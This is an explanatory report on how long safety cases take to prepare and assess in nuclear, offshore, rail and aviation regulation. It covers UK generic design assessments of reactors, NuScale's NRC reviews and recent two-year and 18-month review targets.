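# How long safety cases take to prepare and assess in nuclear, offshore, rail and aviation regulation

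## What a safety case is and how to time one

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that wants to run the system writes the case, and a regulator assesses it before the hazardous work starts. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in the late 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale reactor accident. It spread to the North Sea after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations.

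How long such an approval takes matters to anyone who has to plan around it, and now also to people who wonder whether safety cases could suit AI models, which developers release weeks or months apart. Published figures are hard to compare because people time different things under the same name.

Definitions of a safety case vary little. MOD's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from Britain's Ministry of Defence, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a convincing and understandable case that a system is safe in a particular use and setting. ONR's *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for its inspectors, describes it as a structured argument that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life, and the reference to stages matters for timing.

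### A claim, an argument and evidence

ONR expects a reader to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. One of its sample claims is that a reactor's fuel stays intact as a barrier to the release of fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The argument might be that the fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, that the tubes hold as long as they stay below a certain temperature, and that the cooling system keeps them below it in every anticipated fault. Each step needs evidence. Here that would be experiments that heat sample tubes until they burst, calculations of the peak temperature in each fault, and reports that compare the computer code behind those calculations with real measurements.

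An assessor looks for weak points in the safety case's argument. For example, the measurements that support the computer code may stop well below the temperature reached in the worst fault. The assessor then asks the applicant (whoever submitted the case) for further tests or a different argument, which delays the decision until the applicant responds.

A real case holds many such claims, with broad claims resting on narrower ones, and usually fills many documents. A facility also has more than one case in its lifetime. A nuclear project typically produces a preliminary safety report during early design, a further case before construction, others before commissioning, and another for operation. The early cases consist largely of intentions and principles, while the operating case needs fully developed arguments and evidence. ONR wants an adequate case in place before the project moves to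 its next stage. Knowing that a safety case took two years is therefore of little use unless we also know which case it was.

### What the regulator decides

Offshore, the regulator accepts or rejects the case itself. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, states in *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) that an operator may carry out only the activities its accepted case provides for. Acceptance can also cover only some stages of a facility's life, though this is uncommon.

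In the nuclear industry the regulator, ONR, licenses sites, and licence conditions require the holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR also assesses developing cases before anyone holds a licence. The main example is the generic design assessment (GDA), in which ONR assesses a reactor design in steps before any application for a particular site. A designer can complete a GDA before anyone has permission to build.

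British rail regulation has moved away from the term "safety case". Regulations made in 2006, administered by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), replaced the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000. A main-line train operator now needs a safety certificate, and a company that manages track or stations needs a safety authorisation. Either document shows that ORR has accepted the company's safety management system, its standing arrangements for controlling risk. Much of the content resembles the old safety case, but ORR is judging how an organisation runs its railway. Putting a type of train on the market requires separate permission.

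Signalling engineers still use the term "safety case". CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, covers both generic systems and systems for one specific application. The previous edition, which the Slovenian standards body published as SIST (2019), has chapters on the structure of the safety case and on generic and specific cases. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, allows a project to refer to an existing generic case to avoid repeating the same assessment. Two signalling projects may therefore both submit a safety case even though one takes much of its evidence from an existing case.

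Aircraft approval rests on compliance with detailed rules. *How it Works* (2026), an outline by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the process into seven phases, from an opening briefing to approval of the factory. Early on, the agency fixes the certification basis, the set of rules that the particular design has to meet. The manufacturer drafts certification plans that list, for each regulation, the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance. The agency then checks the results in detail and for the aeroplane as a whole. The type certificate at the end approves the design and confirms that it complies with the applicable standards. Nobody has to write a single overall argument that the aeroplane is safe, and most of that reasoning is left implicit in the rules.

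Within this process, however, manufacturers write documents much like safety cases. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules for large aeroplanes, defines such an assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. Under the revised rules the manufacturer must, for example, limit the likelihood that two failures combine into a catastrophe when either could have gone unnoticed for more than one flight. Showing this seems to require an argument about failure rates and inspections, backed by evidence. Manufacturers of unusual designs can argue for more, since they may propose alternative safety measures if they demonstrate that these protect equally well. Safety cases and rule-based certification therefore differ partly in degree, according to how far the applicant, rather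 than the rulebook, determines what must be shown.

The larger difference for timing is when the count begins. An offshore operator submits a written case for decision, whereas an aircraft manufacturer applies for a type certificate before the agency has settled the certification basis and flight tests have begun. The period from application to certificate therefore includes design, building and testing. An offshore operator does most of this work outside the period from submission to acceptance.

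### Five measurements

| Measurement | Starts | Ends | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | When the applicant begins work on the evidence and the argument; again at each round of questions | At submission; again when the applicant answers | The regulator's reading and deciding |
| Assessment time | When the regulator receives a valid submission | At the regulator's decision | Everything before submission, including early meetings with the regulator |
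| Total elapsed time | At any event the speaker names, such as the start of design | At any later event the speaker names, such as first operation | Who was working in between, and on what |
| Statutory period | At an event fixed in law, often receipt of the case | On the last day the law allows for a decision, or the first day it allows operation | What happened in practice |
| Effort | With the first hour or cost booked to the work | With the last | Waiting, and the calendar generally |

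Assessment time is the easiest of these to establish because submission and decision both leave dated records. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021), an internal British timetable, counts submission as day 0 and allows until day 15 for an initial review and until day 90 or 180 for the decision, depending on the kind of submission. But the regulator returns a case with little prospect of acceptance at the initial review. If the operator improves and resubmits it, a count from the second submission omits the weeks spent on the first. The count can also omit work done with the regulator before any submission. In Australia, an operator must agree the scope of validation, an independent check, with NOPSEMA before submitting a new case.

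The start of preparation is much harder to date. Engineers study hazards while they design, and few companies announce when they began work on the safety case. Preparation also continues after submission while the applicant answers questions, so it overlaps with assessment, and adding the two times overstates the total.

Some laws limit how long the regulator has to decide on a safety case. Others, including Britain's offshore rules, set how long before operation the company must submit its case. A limit on the regulator may not guarantee a decision within that time. NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case, but within that period it may instead tell the operator that it cannot yet decide and propose a timetable. It can therefore take longer than 90 days to accept a case without breaching the legal limit.

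A company can use effort, measured in hours or money, to work out how many people to hire, but effort is a poor guide to how long a safety case will take and a worse guide to its quality. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 people died, criticised safety cases full of repetitive, impenetrable detail, often included to justify an invoice. ONR reproduces the criticism for its inspectors.

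### One project, three durations

Suppose a company wants to build a gas platform in a country whose law gives the regulator 90 days to decide on a new safety case. The law also allows a clock stop, which pauses the 90 days while the applicant answers questions. The project and its dates are fictional.

| Date | Event | Regulator's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2021 | Design of the platform starts | Not running |
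| 5 September 2022 | A team starts work on the safety case | Not running |
| 3 April 2024 | The company submits the case | Starts at day 0 |
| 31 May 2024 | The regulator asks for a new fire analysis | Stops at day 58 |
| 3 February 2025 | The company delivers the analysis | Restarts at day 58 |
| 3 March 2025 | The regulator accepts the case | Ends at day 86 |
| 2 June 2025 | The shipyard finishes the platform | Not running |

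Three people at a conference give different but truthful answers about how long this project took. The head of the regulator says approval takes 90 days, the legal limit, which the office met. The company's safety manager says 11 months, counting from submission to acceptance. The chief executive says 4 years, counting from the first design work to acceptance.

A fourth figure, for preparation, would be about 27 months: 19 before submission and 8 spent on the fire analysis. Adding the 11 months of assessment gives 38, which counts the 8 months of fire analysis twice. Only 30 months passed between the team's start and acceptance. Suppose the regulator's specialists booked 900 hours. That effort is roughly what two people work full time in 86 days, and no one could have estimated it from any of the durations.

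The 90-day limit covers only the regulator's time, so it doesn't predict when a case will be accepted. A planner who used it as a forecast in April 2024 would have expected acceptance on 2 July, eight months too early. Acceptance took 334 calendar days, but only 86 counted towards the regulator's limit. The company spent the other 248 working on its answer, so the full 334 days can't be attributed to a slow regulator. The same events would be counted differently under other legal systems. In Australia, for example, if NOPSEMA had proposed to reject the case, a resubmission would have restarted the 90 days.

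It would also be a mistake to read the chief executive's 4 years as the time that safety assessment takes, because the regulator's clock ran for about 6% of that period. If the regulator had answered every letter on the day it arrived, acceptance would have come 86 days sooner, but the platform would still have been in the shipyard until June 2025. Building can often continue while a case is being prepared or assessed. In Australia, for instance, the ban on working without an accepted case applies at the offshore site, and NOPSEMA notes that it does not extend to construction in a shipyard. Preparation is harder to separate from design. ONR would ideally like companies to develop the case in step with the design, and a hazard study that leads engineers to move a fire wall is part of both. Where to draw the line between them is a judgement, but the 4 years are not a measure of assessment time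 wherever one draws it.

The last common error is to compare the assessment time for a revision with that for a new safety case. Suppose the company asks to add a compressor to the platform, submits a revision of its safety case on 2 March 2026, and has it accepted on 30 March. It would be wrong to report that the regulator has cut its assessment time from 11 months to 28 days. A revision is a changed version of a case that the regulator has already accepted, and the assessors look mainly at what has changed. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator tells its specialists that they need not reassess information it accepted earlier, and Australian law allows 30 days for a revision and 90 for a new case. It is misleading in the same way to compare a derivative aircraft with an entirely new type, or a signalling project that draws on a generic safety case with one that has none. Revisions also differ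 in scope. One may cover a single compressor and another the decommissioning of the whole platform, so the 28 days are a poor guide even to the assessment time for the company's next revision.

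## Assessing a reactor design in the UK: two to ten years

Three British regulators carry out the generic design assessment (GDA), which comes before any application for a particular site. ONR looks at safety, security and safeguards (the measures that keep nuclear material out of weapons). The Environment Agency in England and Natural Resources Wales look at waste and discharges. The process goes back to a 2006 government energy review. As ONR explains in *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), the idea was that a standard design with a well-developed safety case would take less time to assess when a builder came forward. A GDA is voluntary, but ONR expects companies will usually ask for one.

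Full assessments have taken about four to ten years. Shorter ones, which stop after a first technical judgement, have taken about two. These are elapsed times. Preparation and assessment overlap heavily because the applicant keeps submitting documents, and often keeps designing the reactor, while the regulators review the design.

### Initiation, fundamental assessment, detailed assessment

Published GDA durations leave out the time between a company's application to the government and the start of the assessment. During this time, the government decides whether to ask the regulators to assess the design. GE Vernova Hitachi applied in December 2022 with the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR*. The government asked the regulators to assess it in June 2023, and the GDA opened on 25 January 2024, 13 months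 after the application. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, waited five months, from November 2021 to April 2022. Some companies also hold early talks with the regulators or go through a preliminary design review, which the published durations also exclude.

In Step 1, initiation, the applicant and the regulators agree the scope, the timetable and the information the applicant will submit. The regulators also check that the applicant has the management arrangements to see the assessment through, and they begin to learn the design but do not yet assess it. In ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, a joint statement of May 2026, the regulators say the length of this step may depend on things outside their control, such as how ready the applicant is and how well it knows British expectations. In recent assessments the step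 has taken nine to twelve months.

In Step 2, fundamental assessment, the regulators begin assessing the design and look for anything that would rule out building it in Great Britain. ONR calls such a problem a fundamental shortfall. Its inspectors cover 21 technical topics, from civil engineering to chemistry, and sample the submissions broadly instead of checking every page. They need to see the main safety claims, the methods and engineering codes behind them, and enough analysis to make the claims credible. Rolls-Royce SMR submitted the top-level chapters of its case at the start of Step 2 and supporting documents throughout, and ONR sampled more than 900 submissions.

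Step 2 leaves some large questions open. British law requires the operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR was satisfied with Rolls-Royce SMR's approach to this, but found that it could not judge whether the reactor met the requirement until the design and the safety case had matured. Early radiation dose calculations also gave ONR confidence that the reactor was likely to meet its numerical targets, but the full set of analyses was still to come.

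Those analyses belong to Step 3, detailed assessment. The applicant now has to supply the evidence, including calculations of what happens in each fault, estimates of how likely different chains of failures are, and studies of security threats and hazards such as fire. For the Rolls-Royce SMR, the agreed schedule listed more than 1,000 documents. The inspectors still work by sampling, but they examine the samples in more detail. The Environment Agency also consults the public on its preliminary findings if the applicant has agreed a scope wide enough for full approval. If significant issues remain at the end, the regulators can add further steps.

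When a design passes Step 3, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC). The Environment Agency's equivalent is a Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA). These confirm that a power station built to the design should be capable of meeting British standards for safety, security and environmental protection. They do not permit construction, for which the prospective operator still needs planning permission, environmental permits and a nuclear site licence. The Environment Agency takes its GDA work into account when deciding on permits for the site.

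An applicant may instead stop after Step 2 and receive only a Step 2 statement from each regulator. In the *Generic Design Assessment Step 2 Statement for the BWRX-300* (2025), ONR confirmed that it had so far found no significant issue that might prevent a DAC or permission to build. The judgement is valid for ten years but does not guarantee permission at any site. ONR will try not to reassess what it has already found adequate, but warns that it may have to re-examine some aspects because the design will probably change and any later assessment will be more detailed.

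### The record since 2007

The dates below come mainly from the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*, but the day of the UK HPR1000's approval comes from ONR's list of previous assessments. The durations in months are calculated from these dates, up to early December 2026 for the two unfinished assessments.

| Design | Start | End | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 | December 2012 | 60 to 71 | DAC and SoDA |
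| AP1000 | 2007 | March 2017 | 111 to 122, including a pause | DAC and SoDA |
| UK ABWR | January 2014 | December 2017 | 47 | DAC and SoDA |
| UK HPR1000 | January 2017 | 7 February 2022 | 61 | DAC and SoDA |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 3 April 2022 | In Step 3 | 56 so far | None yet beyond Step 2 statements |
| Holtec SMR-300 | 18 October 2023 | 31 March 2026 | 29 | Step 2 statements only |
| BWRX-300 | 25 January 2024 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Step 2 statements only |
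| Natrium | 5 June 2026 | In Step 1 | 6 so far | None yet |

The UK EPR and AP1000 figures are ranges because their start date is given only as a year. The UK ABWR's 47 months is also uncertain. ONR dates that assessment from 2013, which would make it 48 to 59 months, perhaps because the Environment Agency's start date leaves out the preparatory step. The shortest recorded time for a full assessment is therefore about four years, which may be a slight underestimate.

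The AP1000's ten years include a period when Westinghouse, its designer, put the assessment on hold because it had no customer in Britain, so they are a poor estimate of how long the regulators and an active applicant need. The Environment Agency consulted the public on the AP1000 and on the UK EPR, designed by EDF and Areva, over the same months of 2010, and gave both designs an interim SoDA in December 2011. EDF and Areva finished 12 months later and Westinghouse 63 months later. The Environment Agency's account does not date the pause, but if the remaining work took the same 12 months as on the UK EPR, the pause lasted about 51 months and the assessment itself took five to six years. Westinghouse may have had harder questions left to answer, in which case the pause was shorter.

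The table also leaves out designs that never finished, which matters when using its durations for planning. ONR counted the Rolls-Royce SMR as the seventh design to begin a GDA, and only four of the earlier six completed it.

All four full assessments followed an older process with four steps. The regulators cut it to three in 2019 and let applicants stop after Step 2. The Environment Agency now expects the three steps to take around four years, but no design has yet completed them. The Rolls-Royce SMR, the first design to attempt all three, passed the four-year mark in April 2026.

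### The Rolls-Royce SMR: 53 months, 57 months and counting

Sources give two end dates for the Rolls-Royce assessment. World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses* reported the forecast from April 2023, when Step 1 had just finished. The assessment was then expected to take 53 months in total and end in August 2026. In July 2024, at the end of Step 2, ONR replaced that forecast with one of 57 months, ending in December 2026.

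The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* breaks the 57 months down as follows.

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | April 2022 to March 2023 | 12 |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | April 2023 to July 2024 | 16 |
| 3. Detailed assessment | August 2024 to December 2026 (planned) | 29 |

Step 2 took 16 months, as the regulators had forecast. The original total of 53 months therefore allowed 25 months for Step 3. The entire four-month slip came from a longer plan for Step 3, made before that step began.

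The December 2026 end date has also slipped. In July 2026 the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) announced that the public consultation would open in February 2027. The agency considers the responses before it decides on a SoDA, so it can't finish in December. The company's own schedule, which Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) revised in July, also runs past December, with version 4 of its case due at the end of 2026 and version 5, the last that the regulators will assess, in March 2027. In early December 2026 the design is 56 months into its GDA and still in Step 3. The Environment Agency's list of assessments gives no new end date.

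Earlier assessments allow a rough estimate of when the Rolls-Royce SMR decision will come. The last two full GDAs had consultations of about 12 weeks. If this one is as long, it will close around May 2027, and a decision that same month would bring the total to 61 months. That would be very quick, since the UK ABWR received its approval about 12 months after its consultation opened, and the UK HPR1000 about 13. The same interval would put the Rolls-Royce SMR decision in February or March 2028, about 70 months after the start. The regulators are trying to work faster than they did then, so the total may well fall between 61 and 70 months.

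One example helps explain why Step 3 is slow. British regulators expect an applicant to show that its design uses the best available techniques to limit radioactive waste and discharges. In March 2026 the Environment Agency sent the company a regulatory observation, a formal notice of a potential shortfall that needs new work. In the notice, *Demonstration of Best Available Techniques (BAT) for the Rolls-Royce SMR design* (2026), the agency said that the company had not fully identified the main radioactive substances of environmental concern, that the link between claims and evidence was unclear in places, and that some arguments were presented as complete while the design work behind them was still going on. The agency thought the company could fix these problems during Step 3, but called the timescales "challenging" given that the design was still maturing.

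Rolls-Royce SMR's answer was to merge four reports into one, submit that in March 2026 and submit a final version in December. The company is also hiring more staff for its environmental team. The design has changed in the meantime, so the public will comment on a case that describes an earlier version of the reactor than the one the regulators will finally judge. The company has to list the differences, topic by topic, so that the assessors can follow them. It is hard to say whether this topic alone has delayed the end date.

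In April 2026, before the assessment of its design had finished, Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract to deliver Britain's first small modular reactors, on Anglesey in north Wales.

### Why two steps are not a faster version of three

The Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of the BWRX-300 took 23 months, compared with 61 months for the UK HPR1000. In the press release *GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*, ONR's head of the assessment called it the quickest GDA so far and said this was possible because the applicant chose a two-step assessment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that British regulators have cut the time for approving a reactor by more than 60%.

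ONR warns in *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) that its conclusions cannot be compared with those of the older full assessments, because the scope and objective differ. The accident calculations in the submitted case mostly assumed a reactor running at power. Analyses for all other operating modes, and for accidents away from the reactor itself, were not available. Outside the main power buildings, the design consisted of little more than requirements. The applicant had also generally put off showing that the reactor met requirements specific to Britain until there was a British project. These gaps were acceptable because the case was meant to support a Step 2 judgement, and ONR praised its quality, but a DAC would have required all the missing work.

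That work still has to happen before safety-significant construction can start, either in a Step 3 or during a project at a particular site. The Environment Agency attached the same condition to its findings on Holtec's reactor in *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300*, and reserved the right to find further shortfalls. The agency also does not consult the public in a two-step assessment.

The missing part is unlikely to be quick, though how long it would take is uncertain. Rolls-Royce SMR planned 29 months for Step 3 and will overrun. The UK HPR1000 finished its initial, high-level technical assessment in November 2018, 22 months after it started, and then needed another 39 months to reach approval. The old steps do not match the new ones exactly, but the UK HPR1000 took about as long as the BWRX-300 to get an early technical verdict, and was then only about a third of the way through.

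A fairer comparison is between designs at the end of the new Step 2.

| Design | Step 1, months | Step 2, months | Total to end of Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWRX-300 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Holtec SMR-300 | 9 | 20 | 29 |

By this measure the BWRX-300 was five or six months quicker than the others, a useful saving but much less than the 38 months suggested by comparing it with the UK HPR1000. All three took about two years, which the Environment Agency considers normal for reaching this point.

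### What the regulators took from abroad

The United States and Canada were reviewing the BWRX-300 at the same time as Britain. In March 2024 ONR signed an agreement with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) to share technical knowledge and judgements. According to ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026), ONR benefited from a joint NRC and CNSC review of the unusual way of constructing the reactor building, and from the CNSC's detailed examination of how reliable the separate shutdown systems would be. GE Vernova Hitachi also presented its control systems to all three regulators together, so it did not have to explain them three times.

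The reactor building is an example of how ONR uses such work. Its walls would be steel modules filled with concrete, a method new to British reactors. ONR describes its reasoning in *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*, a joint policy that the British regulators published in May 2026. Inspectors first checked how much of the other regulators' reasoning they could see, and found that they had access to both published reports and detailed technical work. They then checked whether the foreign standards were close enough to British ones, and found that they were well-established international codes. Finally, they considered how much safety depended on the conclusion. Because the building is one of the main barriers against a release of radioactive material, ONR did not simply accept the foreign conclusion. Its inspectors held workshops with both regulators, sampled the evidence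 to confirm the regulators' findings, and examined topics that those regulators had not yet covered.

ONR could rely less on other regulators' work for Holtec's SMR-300, because it was the first to reach a formal judgement on whether that design was adequate. The CNSC had completed the first phase of a review in 2020, but that review covered a 160-megawatt predecessor, and Holtec nearly doubled the power before the GDA began. The fuel was an exception, because Holtec planned to use standard fuel and control rod assemblies made by Framatome, which run in many reactors and which the NRC had already assessed. Fuel matters a great deal for safety, but there was little new about these assemblies, so ONR only checked that the SMR-300 would use them within their proven limits.

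ONR says that using the foreign work on the reactor building shortened its assessment, but it doesn't say by how much. We can't work this out from the Step 2 times in the table above, because they cover only three designs, which differ in many other ways. Step 2 took 12 months for the BWRX-300 and 20 for the SMR-300, but the Rolls-Royce SMR took 16 even though no regulator had examined it before. The BWRX-300 also had other advantages. GE Vernova Hitachi delivered a complete set of documents at the start of Step 2, which the Environment Agency credits with allowing the faster pace. ONR had also spent years on the UK ABWR, an earlier reactor of the same family, and did not repeat that work where the design or methods were the same or very similar.

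International law obliges Britain to keep an independent nuclear regulator, so ONR can use a foreign assessment as evidence but can't simply adopt the foreign regulator's decision. A safety case written for one country also doesn't always make sense in another. ONR noted that parts of the BWRX-300 documents cited American requirements without explaining why they should apply elsewhere. Both examples come from Step 2, where ONR judges whether a design is fundamentally adequate. Nobody has yet shown how much time a foreign review can save in a detailed assessment, which takes up most of the process.

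The May 2026 policy should make it easier to reuse material prepared for a foreign regulator. Previously, applicants had to show for themselves how that material met British expectations. British regulators will now approach their foreign counterparts directly, so applicants may need to write fewer documents specifically for Britain. Applicants remain responsible for showing that the design complies with British law.

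### The two-year target

In September 2025 ONR and the NRC agreed to aim to review reactor designs within two years. In May 2026 the British regulators explained how they intend to meet that target. Step 1 will become a separate activity, outside the two years, that a company can carry out alongside its early talks with the regulators. A company will also have to meet stricter conditions before Step 2 or Step 3 can begin, because the regulators have found that assessment goes most smoothly when the design is stable and all the documents arrive at the start. If the design changes significantly or documents arrive late, the assessment will take longer than two years.

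Comparisons between future and past durations need to allow for this. Without Step 1, the Rolls-Royce plan falls from 57 months to 45, and the UK HPR1000's assessment from 61 months to about 51. Two years would still be roughly half of either. But part of the reduction may come from moving work to before the count starts, since a company that must arrive with a stable design and complete documents will spend longer preparing. The total time would then fall by less than the two-year figure suggests, though the change could still benefit everyone because assessors would not have to read chapters that the designers are about to rewrite.

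The next applicants will test the plan. TerraPower began a three-step GDA of Natrium, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in June 2026. In September the government directed the regulators to assess the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, which had applied in June. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that the process is expected to take about three years, which would fit one year of initiation and two of assessment. The regulators have not set a start date because they must first agree on timescales and resources with X-energy.

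## Licensing a reactor after or without a generic assessment

After a GDA, a company that wants to build in Britain still needs a nuclear site licence, and then ONR's permission at the main stages of construction, commissioning and operation. American companies can seek approval of a design on its own or apply directly to build a particular plant. TerraPower applied to build in Wyoming and received approval for a construction permit about two years later. A full GDA takes four to ten years, but it settles much more about the reactor than a construction permit does.

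### Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C

Much of ONR's assessment for a British site licence is of whether the company can run a nuclear site, whether it has arrangements for meeting the licence conditions, and whether the site is suitable. ONR's *Licence Condition Arrangements* (2012) covers 36 conditions for Hinkley Point C in Somerset. ONR also assesses the safety case as it stands at that stage. Its report on the Hinkley Point C safety case, *NNB Genco* (2012), is dated a week before the licence.

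EDF Energy's subsidiary NNB GenCo received that licence on 26 November 2012. World Nuclear News' *First site licence for UK new build* described it as the result of over three years of assessment, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) had advised on the application process since 2009. Neither account gives the date of the formal application, so the three years may include early talks. ONR licensed the site shortly before it approved the reactor design, the UK EPR, in December 2012, so licensing overlapped with the GDA.

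Sizewell C, in Suffolk, will have two reactors of the same type. According to ONR's *Sizewell C*, the company applied on 30 June 2020 and the licence took effect on 7 May 2024, 46 months later. ONR had nearly finished by July 2022, when it announced in *Progress update* (2022) that the application met almost all the requirements. It was satisfied with the organisation and the site, but said two matters stood in the way of a licence. Shaw (2024) identifies these in *Sizewell C granted nuclear site licence* as the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land. The licence took effect 22 months after the update. ONR's final report, of April 2024, drew heavily on its July 2022 report, so nearly half of the elapsed time had little to do with technical assessment.

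Neither licence allowed the company to start building the parts of the plant that matter for nuclear safety. The company needs further permissions to do that, each based on a version of the safety case that covers the next stage. ONR's *Reports related to decision to grant licence* lists reports on several of these permissions for Hinkley Point C, including those on the first nuclear safety concrete (March 2017), the pumping station (July 2018), and concrete for the first unit's nuclear island, which is the reactor building and those around it (November 2018). The first of these reports came 52 months after the licence. But ONR assesses such a request only when the company makes it, so the interval does not measure assessment time.

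Sizewell C must go through the same sequence. Current±'s *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C* reports that the company must seek permission at key construction and commissioning stages, up to the start of commercial operation and beyond. Once a British station is running, its operator must also review the whole safety case, normally every ten years.

Because a GDA is voluntary, a company can apply for a site licence without one. Last Energy, an American developer, appears to be doing this. In January 2025 it signalled that it would apply for a licence to build four of its PWR-20 reactors at Llynfi in south Wales. According to ONR's *Licensing of new reactors*, the company's early engagement with the regulator began in May 2024.

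### NuScale's first design: six years

In the United States, NRC staff first check whether an application is complete enough to review. Once they accept it, they send the applicant formal questions, known as requests for additional information, and audit supporting material such as calculations and test results. They set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation, which goes through several drafts. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the work on major applications.

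The NRC makes its decision after the final safety evaluation. For a construction permit, the commissioners who head the agency vote after a mandatory hearing. For a design certification, which approves a standard design for use at many sites, the NRC has to write a new regulation.

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, was the first to obtain certification for a small modular reactor. The dates below come from NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, except the last, which comes from World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*.

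| Stage | Completed | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| NRC receives the application | 6 January 2017 | |
| Acceptance check | 23 March 2017 | 2.5 |
| Preliminary evaluation and questions | 16 April 2018 | 13 |
| Evaluation with open items, and the committee's review of it | 12 July 2019 | 15 |
| Evaluation with no open items | 12 December 2019 | 5 |
| The committee's second review | 31 July 2020 | 7.5 |
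| Final safety evaluation | 28 August 2020 | 1 |
| Certification | January 2023 | 29 |

The staff had planned to take 42 months from acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation, and they took 41, or almost 44 months from receipt of the application. Certification took six years because making the regulation took another 29 months after the staff finished their technical review. The regulation took effect in late February 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported.

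According to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, NuScale began talks with the NRC in 2008 and paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of staff time before it applied. NuScale Power (2020) reported spending over $500 million and using over 2 million labour hours, roughly what 1,100 people work in a year, though much of this probably went on engineering it would have had to do anyway. The application ran to more than 12,000 pages. The company also submitted 14 topical reports, each on a single method or feature, and made more than 2 million pages of supporting information available for audits. NuScale says the first phase of the review took the NRC 115,000 hours.

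NuScale also applied before it had finished the design. In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the NRC reported that the company had not completed the required piping design when it applied, and did the calculations during the review. NuScale had also not finished testing a new valve system for emergency cooling, and the test results led to numerous design changes during the review. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which arose because the design or the supporting information was incomplete.

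The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer each question within 30 days. The company asked for 60 days and met that limit about 70% of the time on the main application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues, and they delayed the draft evaluation of key chapters, including those on how the reactor behaves in accidents. The NRC also criticized its own review. It had divided the work among specialist branches, whose staff did not always know how much their topic mattered to the overall risk, and it had sometimes sent formal questions when it would have been better to start with an audit.

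The NRC reviewed NuScale's second design, the US460, in about half the time it took to review the first. NuScale applied in January 2023, and the NRC accepted the application that July and approved the design in May 2025 (NRC, 2025). The review took 22 months, not counting the six months between application and acceptance. It was faster partly because the US460 draws on the certified design. NuScale also sought a standard design approval this time, which rests on the staff's safety evaluation and does not require a new regulation.

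### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He argued that the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, had drawn out its reviews and so maximised its fees. He directed it to set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running.

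Under the order, the clock starts at the first required step in the regulatory process and can stop only because of a failure by the applicant. The NRC is to enforce the deadlines through caps on the hourly fees it can recover, so an overrun costs the agency money.

As of early December 2026, no NRC rule contains that 18-month deadline. The agency has instead shortened its milestones, the target dates against which it reports its performance under an earlier law. It now allows 18 months to review a new design, a construction permit or an operating licence. This period runs from the end of the acceptance check to the final safety evaluation, so it excludes both the check and the licensing decision. The NRC has left fixed deadlines for final decisions to a future rule.

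The acceptance check before the NRC staff's review and the commissioners' decision after it can add several months. In 2026 the NRC took 41 days to accept an application from Eden Radioisotopes for a small reactor to make medical isotopes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026). NuScale's second design waited six months for acceptance, and the commissioners took three months to decide on TerraPower's permit. If an application spends two months in the acceptance check, 18 in review and three before the commissioners, the decision comes after 23 months even though the NRC has met its milestone. Congress had set a similar limit a year before the order. For certain applications, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 allows 18 months for the staff's review and 25 months for the decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

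A company that applies for a construction permit and then an operating licence goes through two separate reviews of up to 18 months each. The two reviews would still be much quicker than in 2021, when the NRC expected them to take six to seven years together, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an American think tank. It estimated three to four years for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation.

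The NRC has completed several rules under the order. The NRC (2026) adopted the fee caps in June, and they took effect on 17 August 2026. In October it adopted a rule that lets applicants use the energy or war department's earlier authorisation of a reactor design as part of their evidence.

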